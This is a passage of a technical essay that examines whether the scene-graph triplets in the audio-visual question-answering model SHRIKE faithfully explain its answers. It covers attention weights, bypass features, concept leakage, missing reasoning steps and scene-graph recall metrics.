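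Choosing only the top ten makes the scores hard to train. A neural network learns by making small changes that reduce its errors, but a small change in a score usually leaves the same ten selected. The answer then stays the same, so nothing indicates whether the score should go up or down. Designers can get around this, for instance by multiplying each selected feature by its weight. A higher weight would then give the triplet more influence on the answer, and training could raise the weights of triplets that help.

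The published formula returns the selected features without multiplying them by their scores. If the code does only this, errors in the answers never train the scores directly. The question vector may still change during training because other parts of SHRIKE use it, but any improvement in how it ranks triplets would be a side effect.

Training the decoder doesn't make its triplet features comparable with question vectors. CLIP was trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, so there is some reason to compare a question with a frame. But the decoder that produces the triplet features was trained only to predict labels, and nothing in that task makes the feature for (person, play, piano) resemble the vector for a question about pianos.

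If the weights multiply the features, a high score suggests that emphasising the triplet tended to help SHRIKE answer correctly during training. Otherwise, it may mean only that two vectors happen to point in a similar direction. The trace looks the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from it which interpretation is right.

### What attention weights can explain

Even well-trained attention weights may not explain an answer. The best-known evidence comes from text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a passage word by word and predict an answer from the attention-weighted average of the resulting vectors. They argued that if the weights explained the predictions, words with high weights should matter more by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

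They found that attention agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the two agreed at about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.16 for questions about news articles.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but a very different set that highlighted "was" produced essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as medical notes in which a few words strongly indicated diabetes. The results were similar for two ways of computing attention, including the scaled dot product that SHRIKE uses.

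Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it learns, so the weights aren't arbitrary numbers that can be swapped out one example at a time. They also argued that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

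Their experiments gave some support to both sides. They trained new models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible, and often succeeded. But when they gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context, the original weights were much more useful on three of four datasets. For film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new models' weights, where 1 is a perfect score. The original weights had therefore captured some information about which words mattered.

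Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed first checking whether performance drops when the learned weights are replaced with equal ones. On one set of news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The nearest equivalent for SHRIKE is removing the selection, which lowers its score by 0.30 percentage points. The two scores measure different things, and removing a selection isn't quite the same as equalising weights, but by this standard there is little reason to debate whether SHRIKE's selection explains its answers.

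Later work has not settled the argument, but it has made the practical advice clearer. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing the highest attention weight often left the prediction unchanged, although highly weighted words still tended to matter more than those with the lowest weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want faithful importance scores for a model's inputs should use methods designed to produce them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

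Two papers treat attention as a starting point for further tests. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews cases in which parts of a model with high attention had little effect on its performance, and concludes that attention weights can't establish a cause without an intervention on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents attention as one plausible hypothesis about a prediction, because different weights can lead to the same output.

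This advice also applies to SHRIKE's scores, which need extra caution because the triplet features have been through several rounds of mixing. A high weight on the slot labelled (person, play, piano) could reflect something else that its feature contains. Jain and Wallace suggested that similar mixing made attention misleading in their models, because each word's vector already contained information from the surrounding words. When they used a simpler encoder that kept the words separate, attention agreed much better with the other measures.

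The weights also have less effect in SHRIKE than in those text models, where a word with twice the weight contributes twice as much to the average. SHRIKE's published formula passes on triplets with weights of 0.40 and 0.01 in the same form if both are in the top ten. Ranking the triplets in a trace by weight would suggest a difference in influence that the formula doesn't create.

Jain and Wallace noted that selecting some inputs and discarding the rest can make an explanation more reliable, because a discarded input can't have affected the output. For SHRIKE, this means only that the features in the two dropped slots did not reach the classifier through the selection. The information in them might still have reached it some other way, and we can't tell from the selection which of the ten remaining slots mattered.

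### Earlier systems that filtered a finished graph

Before SHRIKE, researchers had used attention to choose triplets for an explanation, but from graphs that people had written. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Ghosh, Burachas et al., 2019) used still images from Visual Genome, whose annotations include a box around each object or region. An ordinary question-answering model produced an answer and an attention map from the image. A separate program then searched for annotations to go with them.

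When the annotations included descriptions of regions, the program scored each one as follows:

score = attention inside the box × language-model score × √(length of the description) × 1 / log(area of the box)

The language-model score measures how well the description fits the question and answer as text. For the question "What is this game?" and the answer "tennis", it helped select "a tennis player hitting a ball". When region descriptions were missing, the program applied the same kind of score to objects and relations and joined the relevant ones into a longer description.

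Only one of the four factors, the attention factor, comes from inside the answering model. The language-model score favours descriptions that suit the answer, however the model reached it. The length factor favours detail, so a description four times as long gets twice the score if everything else is equal. When Ghosh and colleagues compared explanations made with and without the attention factor, raters more often preferred those made with it. This suggests that the attention map helps to find relevant descriptions, but using it doesn't make the descriptions part of the model's reasoning.

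The 2020 interface in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* chose objects by a simpler rule, the average attention inside each annotated box, and showed users the top five boxes.

In both systems, the human-written graph labels the regions the model attends to. If the model mistook a tennis racket for a frying pan but attended to the right place, the label would still be "racket". The user would see a true statement about the image and no sign of the mistake.

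The 2020 interface also let users redraw the attention map. The model multiplied its image features by the new map and answered again, so users could see whether attending to a different part of the image changed the answer. Editing the words in the graph could not have changed the answer, because they were not an input to the model. SHRIKE passes its selected triplet features to the part that answers the question, so changing one of them could change the answer.

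## How the triplets reach the answer, and what can bypass them

Whether the triplets could have helped produce an answer depends on how the system connects the two. SHRIKE's classifier receives triplet features alongside other features from the picture and sound. In a *bottleneck*, information from the picture and sound reaches the answer only through the triplets. Other systems give the triplets as text to a language model, which often also receives the video.

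### Triplets beside other features

After the selection step, SHRIKE has ten triplet features for each of its ten segments. A separate part of the network works directly on the picture and sound. It mixes their features with each other and with the words of the question, then condenses the results over time.

Qi and colleagues do the condensing with small networks they call Gaussian experts. Each expert has its own bell-shaped curve over the minute of video, and the question helps set where the curve peaks and how wide it is. For "What is the first instrument that comes in?", a useful curve would be high in the opening seconds and close to zero later. Another set of weights determines how much each expert counts for the question.

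This produces three vectors of 512 numbers, one for the sound and two for patches of the picture. Qi and colleagues join them to the triplet features and pass everything through a fully connected layer that scores the 42 possible answers. Their introduction also mentions cross-attention here, but the sound and picture features reach the classifier either way. The three vectors provide a *bypass*, a route from the video to the answer that doesn't go through the triplets.

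A fully connected layer multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so every answer's score is the sum of a triplet part and a bypass part, plus a constant. In an invented example, the triplets add 0.4 to the score for "piano" and 0.6 to the score for "flute", while the bypass adds 5.1 and 2.0. Ignoring the constants, SHRIKE answers "piano" by 5.5 to 2.6, even though the triplet part is slightly higher for "flute". Anyone with the trained model could calculate the real numbers for a given answer.

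### What the graph adds to accuracy

Qi and colleagues trained versions of SHRIKE without the scene graph, without the new experts, and without either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Version | Sound questions | Picture questions | Questions needing both | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.96 | 83.44 | 72.50 | 76.43 |
| Graph only | 78.52 | 86.13 | 73.18 | 77.56 |
| Experts only | 78.09 | 85.57 | 73.21 | 77.33 |
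| Both | 79.27 | 86.09 | 74.00 | 78.14 |

With the experts in place, the full model is wrong on 21.86% of questions and the version without a graph on 22.67%, so the graph adds 0.81 percentage points of accuracy. Even if the two versions never missed the same question, both would be right on 55.47% of all questions, which is 71% of those the full model gets right. The real overlap is probably much larger, so most of the full model's correct answers can be reached without a graph.

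The trained SHRIKE may still use its graph despite these results, because each row of the table is a separately trained model. A model trained without triplets can learn to get the same information elsewhere. For example, it might detect a flute from the sound features, while the full model relies on the feature for (person, play, flute).

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that the triplets affect some answers. They labelled the same 2,000 videos with two AI models and trained SHRIKE on each set of labels. It scored 72.33% with labels from Qwen3-Omni and 69.76% with labels from the weaker Qwen2.5-Omni. The settings were otherwise identical, so the difference probably comes from what the graph decoder learned. The researchers report only one score for each set of labels, but the gap is more than three times the 0.81 points that the graph adds on the full dataset.

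The gain from the graph could also come from something other than the meaning of the triplets. The decoder adds several layers to the network, and its features can carry many kinds of information about the video. Training the same decoder on shuffled labels would be a useful control. If accuracy rose just as much, the extra layers would be a better explanation than the triplets.

There is another reason to be cautious about differences of around one point. QA-TIGER, the earlier model whose design SHRIKE largely follows, uses ordinary networks as its experts and has no scene graph. When Qi and colleagues ran it themselves, it scored 77.56%, the same as SHRIKE with a graph but without the new experts. If the version of SHRIKE with neither the graph nor the new experts also uses ordinary experts, it should perform about as well as QA-TIGER, but it scores 1.13 points lower, which is as much as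 it gains when the graph is added.

### Gains and losses by question type

SHRIKE's lead over QA-TIGER varies with the type of question:

| Question type | QA-TIGER (%) | SHRIKE (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: counting | 85.25 | 85.84 | +0.59 |
| Sound: comparative | 68.01 | 68.01 | 0.00 |
| Picture: counting | 84.71 | 85.30 | +0.59 |
| Picture: location | 86.29 | 86.86 | +0.57 |
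| Both: existential | 82.49 | 80.26 | −2.23 |
| Both: counting | 78.74 | 79.05 | +0.31 |
| Both: location | 71.41 | 72.72 | +1.31 |
| Both: comparative | 63.94 | 66.76 | +2.82 |
| Both: temporal | 68.86 | 69.83 | +0.97 |

The largest gain is on comparisons that need both picture and sound. This fits the vocabulary, which has relations for position and loudness. But the two models tie on comparisons that need only sound, where loudness triplets should also help.

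SHRIKE does worse on existential questions, such as whether a sound comes from the instrument in the video. This may be partly because of the labels, which probably mark silent performers as playing in some of the synthetic videos. Triplets with that error would push SHRIKE towards the wrong answer, so the worse results would suggest that the triplets affect its answers.

The biggest difference Qi and colleagues report is on a single question, "Where is the first sounding instrument?" SHRIKE answers it correctly 42.44% of the time and QA-TIGER 33.72%. The question requires working out both which instrument sounds first and where it is. Since SHRIKE has both a graph and new experts, none of these comparisons can separate their effects.

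SHRIKE's lead is smaller on MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, a later version of the benchmark whose more evenly balanced answers make guessing from common patterns less effective. Across four combinations of training and test data, the lead is 0.09 to 0.37 points, compared with 0.58 on the original. SHRIKE gains more than a point on picture questions in all four, but surprisingly loses to QA-TIGER on sound questions in three, even though the main novelty of its graph is that it includes sound.

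### Triplets as the only input

*Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Hildebrandt, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of a bottleneck in a system for still images. The system answers a question by moving through a scene graph. It starts at a hub connected to every node, follows relations from one node to the next, and gives the node where it stops as the answer. During training it receives a reward of 1 for stopping at the right node and 0 otherwise.

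The program never receives the image. Each node and relation starts as a standard word vector for its label, and a network then mixes in information from neighbouring nodes. Two nodes labelled "cat" can therefore differ only through their place in the graph, which a reader can also see.

On graphs that people had made for GQA, the system answered 90.63% of questions correctly, slightly above the 89.3% reported for humans. With machine-made graphs, accuracy was 53.24%, even when Hildebrandt and colleagues counted only open questions whose answer was somewhere in the graph. In a bottleneck, the model can't go back to the image, so errors and omissions in the graph are hard to make up for.

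This design guarantees that everything the system uses from the image is in the graph, but the walk isn't necessarily a complete explanation. Each node's vector includes information from its neighbours, so a triplet off the path can affect where the program goes next. The system could also guess from the wording of a question without using the triplets, especially if the answer is yes or no.

The silent-video model by Khan and colleagues has no bypass either. But the part that answers receives feature vectors instead of labels, and these vectors could contain information that a reader can't see.

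### Triplets as text for a language model

*Bridging Vision Language Models and Symbolic Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Ma, Pathak and Wang, 2025) presents SG-VLM, which passes triplets to a vision-language model as words. SG-VLM uses video frames without sound, and the vision-language model needs no further training.

The first stage builds graphs for 16 frames. The vision-language model lists the objects in each frame and describes actions as triplets, while separate object-detection and depth-estimation programs supply the spatial relations. The system also writes a caption for the whole video and uses it to look for actions that continue across frames. In the second stage, the model selects the frames relevant to the question and keeps their graphs. In the third stage, it receives those graphs, the question and the original video frames, and answers the question.

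In one of the paper's examples, the question about a video of two cats is "why does the brown cat watch the other cat eat food?" The selected triplets include (orange cat, watching, tabby cat) and (tabby cat, eating, food). The model correctly answers that the cat is waiting for its turn. The triplets are relevant, but they don't include waiting for a turn, which the model could also have inferred directly from the frames.

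Ma and colleagues tested four vision-language models on three benchmarks, with and without graphs. Adding the selected graphs lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One version of InternVL fell from 84.1% to 81.1% on NExT-QA, a benchmark about causes and the order of events. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which rose from 69.6% to 70.2% on iVQA, a set of short instructional clips. Listing only the objects, without relations, worked better than the selected graphs in eight of the 12 comparisons. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models identify objects more reliably than relations.

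The graphs did help with some types of question in a breakdown of NExT-QA results, raising accuracy from 68.2% to 71.5% on questions about what happens next and from 67.8% to 70.0% on counting. Ma and colleagues also credit the graphs with improving causal reasoning, but in this breakdown every version with a graph did worse on both types of causal question.

The same untrained model answered with and without the graphs, so these changes must come from the text added to the prompt, though that text may only have distracted the model. Text also lets a user read exactly the triplets the model received. But the model still receives the video frames, so it can use them to give an answer that has nothing to do with the triplets.

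### When a feature carries more than its label

Another problem with SHRIKE, besides its bypass, is that its classifier receives a feature of 512 numbers for each triplet, while people see only the label. Two features can have the same label and still differ in a way that changes the answer.

An invented example with three numbers per feature shows how. Suppose the label network scores (person, play, piano) with the first number and (person, play, flute) with the second, and ignores the third. The answer classifier scores "piano" as the first number plus the third, and "flute" as the second minus the third:

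| Triplet feature | Label | Score for "piano" | Score for "flute" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (person, play, piano) | 5 | −1 | piano |
| (3, 1, −2) | (person, play, piano) | 1 | 3 | flute |

Both features get the same label with the same 88% probability. The third number could reflect which instrument came in first. A reader of the two traces would see identical triplets and no reason for the different answers.

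This is *leakage*, where the feature carries information beyond its label and the model uses that information to answer. SHRIKE's features can hold far more than their labels. Choosing one of 645 labels takes about 9.3 bits, while a feature of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each has 8,192. The features may not contain any extra information, but nothing in the decoder's training would remove it.

Researchers have mostly studied leakage in *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict named properties, or concepts, and then answer using only those predictions. A model for bird photographs might predict wing colour and size, then name the species. An encoder g turns the input x into concept values ĉ = g(x), and a second part f turns those into an answer ŷ = f(ĉ). In a video-and-audio question-answering model, the triplets could serve as the concepts.

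The formal definition of leakage uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's internal value for it, and Y the correct answer. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Suppose a set of duets has a piano and a flute playing in every segment, and the piano came in first in half of the duets. The triplet (person, play, piano) is true throughout, so it gives no information about which instrument came in first, and I(C; Y) = 0. If the feature behind the triplet reveals the order, I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit, all of which is leakage. A feature can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the one labelled (person, play, piano) might reveal that a cello is playing.

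### How much leakage researchers have found

The measurements so far come from still images and tables of numbers, not video with sound. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a task leakage score as the difference between the two quantities above, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. Negative results count as zero.

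Parisini and colleagues found that a model can have leakage even when its accuracy is perfect. Two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes both predicted the concepts and answers with 100.0% accuracy. They then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should make no difference if the model uses only the concepts. One model was unaffected, but the other scored 67.4 percentage points below a classifier trained on the true concepts, because it had relied on details of the predicted values that the true ones lacked. Across eight datasets, models with higher task leakage scores tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

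Several causes of leakage that they identify could apply to SHRIKE:

- **Missing concepts.** Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concepts were not enough to determine the answer. SHRIKE's vocabulary can't settle some of the benchmark's questions.
- **A final part that is too simple.** Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons when a linear layer had to learn a non-linear task. SHRIKE's classifier is a single fully connected layer.
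- **Concept values with too much room.** Models leaked more when they represented a yes-or-no concept with an unrestricted number instead of a probability. SHRIKE uses 512 numbers per triplet.

Concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, are the closest of these designs to SHRIKE. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on one such model, trained on bird photographs, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. The remaining vectors evidently carried the information the model needed.

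SHRIKE's frozen decoder may limit the problem, since answer errors can't train it to put extra information into the triplet features. Parisini and colleagues trained concepts and answers together in most of their models. But freezing doesn't remove information already in the features, and they note that training in two stages is known to leak about as much as joint training.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training a concept bottleneck model requires each internal value to predict its concept, but not to contain only that concept. In principle, a value could contain the entire input and still meet this requirement.

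To test this, they left some properties of images out of the concepts and measured how much the models' internal values still revealed about them. In one dataset, the values removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a left-out property relevant to the answer, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network without concepts. They also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant property, and 20.6% in a second dataset. Networks evidently keep some information that doesn't help with the task they were trained on. SHRIKE's decoder could likewise keep information about the order in which instruments enter.

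Leakage in SHRIKE could be measured. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's internal values. The second classifier's improvement over the first estimates I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the internal values provide about the answer once the true concepts are known. For SHRIKE, the first classifier would receive the triplet labels, and the second would receive the labels and the features.

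This measure can catch cases that comparing I(Ĉ; Y) with I(C; Y) would miss, such as when a feature loses some of the information in its label but gains just as much from elsewhere. Makonnen and colleagues tested it mainly on artificial data, where the estimates usually fell as leakage decreased. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, so small amounts of leakage would be hard to detect.

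### Passing on only the labels

Passing on only *hard labels*, meaning the predicted labels without the features or probabilities behind them, can directly prevent this kind of leakage. SHRIKE could replace each triplet feature with a fixed vector for its label. The classifier would then receive the same input for every (person, play, piano) triplet, just as a reader sees the same text. The sound and picture vectors would also have to be removed, because hard labels don't stop information from bypassing the triplets.

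The loss in accuracy depends on how well the concepts determine the answer. Almudévar and colleagues compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a variant that passes on yes-or-no predictions. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.5%. On a dataset where the concepts were weak predictors of the answer, it fell from 99.9% to 24.2%, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success there must have come from leakage.

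They also propose keeping the internal values but penalising any information in them beyond the concept. With a strong penalty, the left-out properties disappeared from the values on that second dataset, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. Both methods are therefore limited by how much the concepts reveal about the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether hard labels prevent leakage entirely. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, models with hard labels had leakage scores close to zero, but they learned their concepts separately from the task. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hard labels can still leak, though less. A pattern of false labels can act as a code. For example, if a decoder wrote (tuba, left, scene) mainly in videos where the piano came in first, a classifier could learn to answer "piano" when it received that triplet. A reader would at least see the unexpected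 tuba and could ask why the decoder included it.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It recommends aiming for *benign* leakage, in which the model keeps the extra information it needs but stores each concept in a known place where a person can change it.

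In one of the experiments, a model had to identify 200 bird species from 22 concepts and a large bypass of 500 values with no assigned meaning. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga also replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalised the model if it then gave the wrong answer. This encourages the model to use the concepts even though it has other information. The model identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a model without leakage, and predicted the concepts almost as well as that model did.

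The model also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two leakage-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, only 2.01 matched.

This is good evidence that a bypass doesn't have to make concepts irrelevant. SHRIKE could adopt a similar training step, though Qi and colleagues don't describe one. But similar top weights don't show how much the other 500 values contributed to a particular answer, which a reader of the trace would want to know.

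Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if a model's concepts are incomplete, they can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. I think incomplete concepts can't fully explain why an answer is correct, but without leakage they can still fully explain why the model gave it.

If the concepts are the model's only input, they account for its answer even when that answer is wrong. A user who mainly wants correct answers may prefer the leaky model at 73.31%, while someone auditing how a model reaches its answers may reasonably accept the one at 47.61%.

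### Steps that leave no triplet

Even with no bypass and no leakage, a trace would leave out part of the reasoning. Triplets describe the scene, but many questions also require the model to perform operations on those descriptions, such as counting, comparing or putting events in order. SHRIKE performs these operations after the selection step and produces no new triplets for them.

For "How many types of musical instruments sound in the video?", the relevant triplets might be (person, play, piano), (person, play, violin) and (person, play, cello), repeated across several segments. To answer "three" from these triplets, a model has to ignore the repeats and count the instruments. A reader can do the same and get the same answer, but that doesn't show that SHRIKE counted them. Its classifier might instead have learned that a certain kind of sound usually goes with the answer "three".

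Comparisons can also take several steps. To tell whether the instrument on the left is louder than the one on the right, a model could use one position triplet to find each instrument, then look for a loudness triplet that links them. The trace may contain all three triplets, but it doesn't show whether the model combined them.

The triplets are most doubtful as a trace of reasoning when the question is about order. Qi and colleagues leave comparisons between segments to the Gaussian experts, which, according to the paper's formulas, process only the sound and picture features. The part of SHRIKE designed to work out when things happen therefore bypasses the triplets. When SHRIKE correctly answers that the piano came in first, the evidence about order may never have passed through a triplet.

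Qi and colleagues plot the experts' curves for some examples. Showing these curves beside the triplets would give users an idea of which moments counted most, but not of what the model found at those moments.

Hildebrandt and colleagues' system makes more of its reasoning visible, but it has a similar gap. Asked whether a number and a wristband in a photograph are the same colour, it goes from "white" to the number, returns to the hub, goes from "black" to the wristband, then moves to a special node for "no". A reader can see that it visited both colours but can't see the comparison itself, which happens when the system chooses the last step.

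Hudson and Manning's question programs for GQA list the operations needed to get from a graph to an answer, so similar programs might fill the gap. A system that ran one on its own triplets could show each operation, such as "count the instruments" or "find the earliest segment", as a separate step with its result.

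## Checking that the triplets are true and cite the right evidence

The most direct way to check whether a trace is correct is to have people watch the video, write down every true triplet, and compare their list with the model's. The model can list false triplets or leave out true ones, so the comparison needs two numbers. *Precision* is the share of the model's triplets that are true, and *recall* is the share of the true triplets that the model lists.

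### Scoring a single segment

Suppose a pianist is on the left of the picture and a flautist is on the right. Both are playing, and the piano is louder. In SHRIKE's vocabulary, five triplets are true: (piano, left, scene), (flute, right, scene), (person, play, piano), (person, play, flute) and (piano, louder than, flute). A model might make these seven predictions, with the most probable first:

| Rank | Prediction | True? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
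|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (person, play, piano) | yes | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | (piano, left, scene) | yes | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | (person, play, violin) | no | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | (flute, right, scene) | yes | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | (flute, louder than, piano) | no | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | (person, hold, flute) | no | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | (person, play, flute) | yes | 57% | 80% |

*Recall@K* counts only the top K predictions, so Recall@3 is 40% and Recall@7 is 80%. It can't reach 100% here because (piano, louder than, flute) isn't on the list.

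The score also depends on the counting rules. A common rule allows only one relation for each pair of things, so "hold" at rank 6 would block "play" at rank 7, and recall would stay at 60%. In *Fix Where It Fails*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a generator called R1-SGG on a benchmark of still images and measured a Recall@100 of 28.35% with one relation allowed per pair and 43.49% with several. In *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics*, Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024) criticised the field's lack of precise definitions and released software to standardise the scores.

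For still images, a match usually requires the right location as well as the right words. *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation* (2018) describes the usual test, in which the model draws a box around each thing and the box must overlap the annotator's by more than half. Overlap here means *intersection over union* (IoU), the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one. SHRIKE draws no boxes, so its triplets could be scored only on their words. If one violinist plays while another sits silently, (person, play, violin) would count as correct even if the decoder had confused the two.

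Image benchmarks usually report recall rather than precision because their labels are incomplete. In an example from *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026), annotators label a person as riding something. The person is also sitting on it, but predicting "sitting on" would lower a model's precision if nobody had recorded that relation. Neau's benchmark therefore includes tests on relations that a human has confirmed to be absent, where a confident false prediction is penalized as much as a miss.

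Precision would be easier to measure for SHRIKE because its vocabulary is small enough for a person to list everything true in a segment. Knowing the precision would also be especially useful to someone reading a trace, because the decoder's training encourages it to fill a slot even when the triplet is probably false.

### How recall hides rare relations

SHRIKE's labels contain 188,324 "play" triplets and only 560 "hold" triplets. A decoder that always wrote "play" would find 99.7% of these triplets without ever detecting a silent performer. If it also found every position and loudness triplet, its recall over the whole dataset would be 99.9%.

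*Mean recall* exposes this failure by calculating recall separately for each relation and then averaging the results:

mR@K = (1/R) × (recall@K for relation 1 + … + recall@K for relation R)

With R = 2, the decoder that always writes "play" scores 100% on "play" and 0% on "hold", for a mean of 50%. Over all six of SHRIKE's relations, the mean would be 83%.

Recall and mean recall can differ widely in practice. *SceneProp* (2025) tested SpeaQ, an image scene-graph generator, which had a Recall@100 of 35.5% and a mean Recall@100 of 17.5%. Neau found that a table giving the most common relation for each pair of object categories could beat a trained model on ordinary recall without using the pixels. The table did much worse than the trained model when each relation counted separately. A table like this would be a good baseline for SHRIKE, since "play" is nearly always the right guess for a person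 and an instrument.

Mean recall can also distort results because it gives every relation equal weight, however rare it is. In a test described in *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (2026), the relations "on", "of" and "in" accounted for 92.4% of the labelled examples, but each of the 12 rarer relations had as much weight as "on". For SHRIKE, one "hold" label would count as much as 336 "play" labels, so a few labelling errors could change the score noticeably. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) also notes that favouring rare relations can raise mean recall but lower ordinary recall. Reporting both scores avoids hiding errors on either common or rare relations.

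For SHRIKE, the reference labels would also have to come from people. If the labelling models marked a silent flautist as playing and the decoder learned to do the same, a comparison with those labels would count the shared mistake as a success. Neau warns that recall often measures agreement with the training data, and found that improvements were about five times as large on a model's own dataset as on other datasets.

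### Where current generators lose true triplets

A low recall score doesn't show what went wrong. Kim and colleagues studied this with three generators for still images: REACT++, EGTR and R1-SGG. They divided the task into five parts, and a labelled triplet counts as found only if the generator gets all five right:

- **box:** it locates both things
- **name:** it names both correctly
- **pair:** it proposes a relation between them
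- **predicate:** it picks the right relation
- **rank:** it puts the triplet in the top K

Kim and colleagues replaced parts of each generator's output with the correct values and measured how much recall improved. The order of the corrections matters. If a generator misses a flute entirely, adding the flute's box recovers no triplets until someone also adds the pair, so whichever correction comes last seems to deserve all the credit. To avoid this, they averaged each part's contribution over all 120 possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value:

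φ(s) = Σ [ |S|! (4 − |S|)! / 5! ] × [ v(S with s) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other four parts, and v(S) is the recall after correcting the parts in S. In the flute example, the box and the pair each get half the credit.

All three generators lost the most Recall@20 at the pair stage, where they often found both objects but didn't relate them. On the standard subset of Visual Genome, R1-SGG, which writes the graph as text, lost another 27.9 points to missing or misplaced boxes, compared with 7.5 points for each of the other two. R1-SGG lost nothing to ranking, while the others lost 11.6 to 16.5 points because correct triplets were too low in their long lists.

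Kim and colleagues then had AI agents rewrite the code around each generator without retraining it. The new code could, for instance, add boxes from another program or run the generator several times. The table shows recall before and after, in per cent:

| Generator and images | Recall@100 | Mean Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| REACT++, Visual Genome | 34.0 → 36.3 | 18.2 → 19.9 |
| EGTR, Visual Genome | 35.2 → 38.8 | 10.1 → 20.2 |
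| R1-SGG, Visual Genome | 24.1 → 38.7 | 6.4 → 15.2 |
| REACT++, PSG | 39.0 → 40.2 | 26.9 → 29.5 |
| R1-SGG, PSG | 28.4 → 44.2 | 11.5 → 37.9 |

Even the improved versions missed more than half of the labelled triplets. Some of these misses are harmless, such as when a generator writes that a person is "on" a horse and the label is "riding". SHRIKE has an easier task because it has 644 possible triplets and most scenes contain only a few things, so its recall could be much higher.

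The same kind of analysis could work for SHRIKE, with fewer parts because SHRIKE has no boxes. Correcting only the instrument names, correcting only the relations, or adding only the missing triplets would show which errors are most common. If most of the loss came from missing loudness comparisons, for example, a reader could still trust the "play" triplets.

### What SHRIKE's answer accuracy says about its triplets

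Qi and colleagues report no recall or precision for SHRIKE's decoder. They evaluate the labels indirectly, by training SHRIKE on different versions of them and comparing how many questions it answers correctly.

In one comparison, accuracy was 61.52% with the raw labels and 62.42% with the corrected ones. The scores for the corrected labels are identical to those in another of their experiments, which used 500 videos, so this comparison probably used the same sample. The published percentages for each question type fit a test of 330 questions, with 50 about sound, 91 about the picture and 189 about both. If that is right, the model answered 206 questions correctly with the corrected labels and 203 with the raw ones. Even if no answer changed from right to wrong, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four.

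Their comparison of Qwen3-Omni's labels with Qwen2.5-Omni's, on 2,000 videos, is more informative. Qwen3-Omni's labels score higher overall (72.33% against 69.76%). The gap is 3.47 points on sound questions and 3.30 points on questions that need both sound and picture, but only 0.20 points on picture questions. This suggests that Qwen3-Omni's labels are more useful mainly because they describe the sound better.

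The triplets may still describe their segments badly. When Qi and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni answer the benchmark's questions directly, it got 67.29% of all questions right but only 59.81% of the sound questions. Labelling six-second segments with a fixed vocabulary is a different task, but the model probably makes many mistakes there too about which instruments are playing and which is louder.

Answer accuracy would be weak evidence that the triplets are true even with a much larger test. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every triplet label used for training, the decoder would learn to write (piano, left, scene) for a piano on the right, but its internal features would be just as informative as before. The answer classifier learns from those features rather than from the written triplets, so it could still learn to answer "right". SHRIKE's accuracy would hardly change, but almost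 every position triplet in its traces would be false.

Measuring answer accuracy also leaves most triplets untested. Each video has about 50 labelled triplets and five questions, so many triplets aren't relevant to any question. SHRIKE answers nearly as well without a graph, so its other features can also compensate for errors in the relevant triplets.

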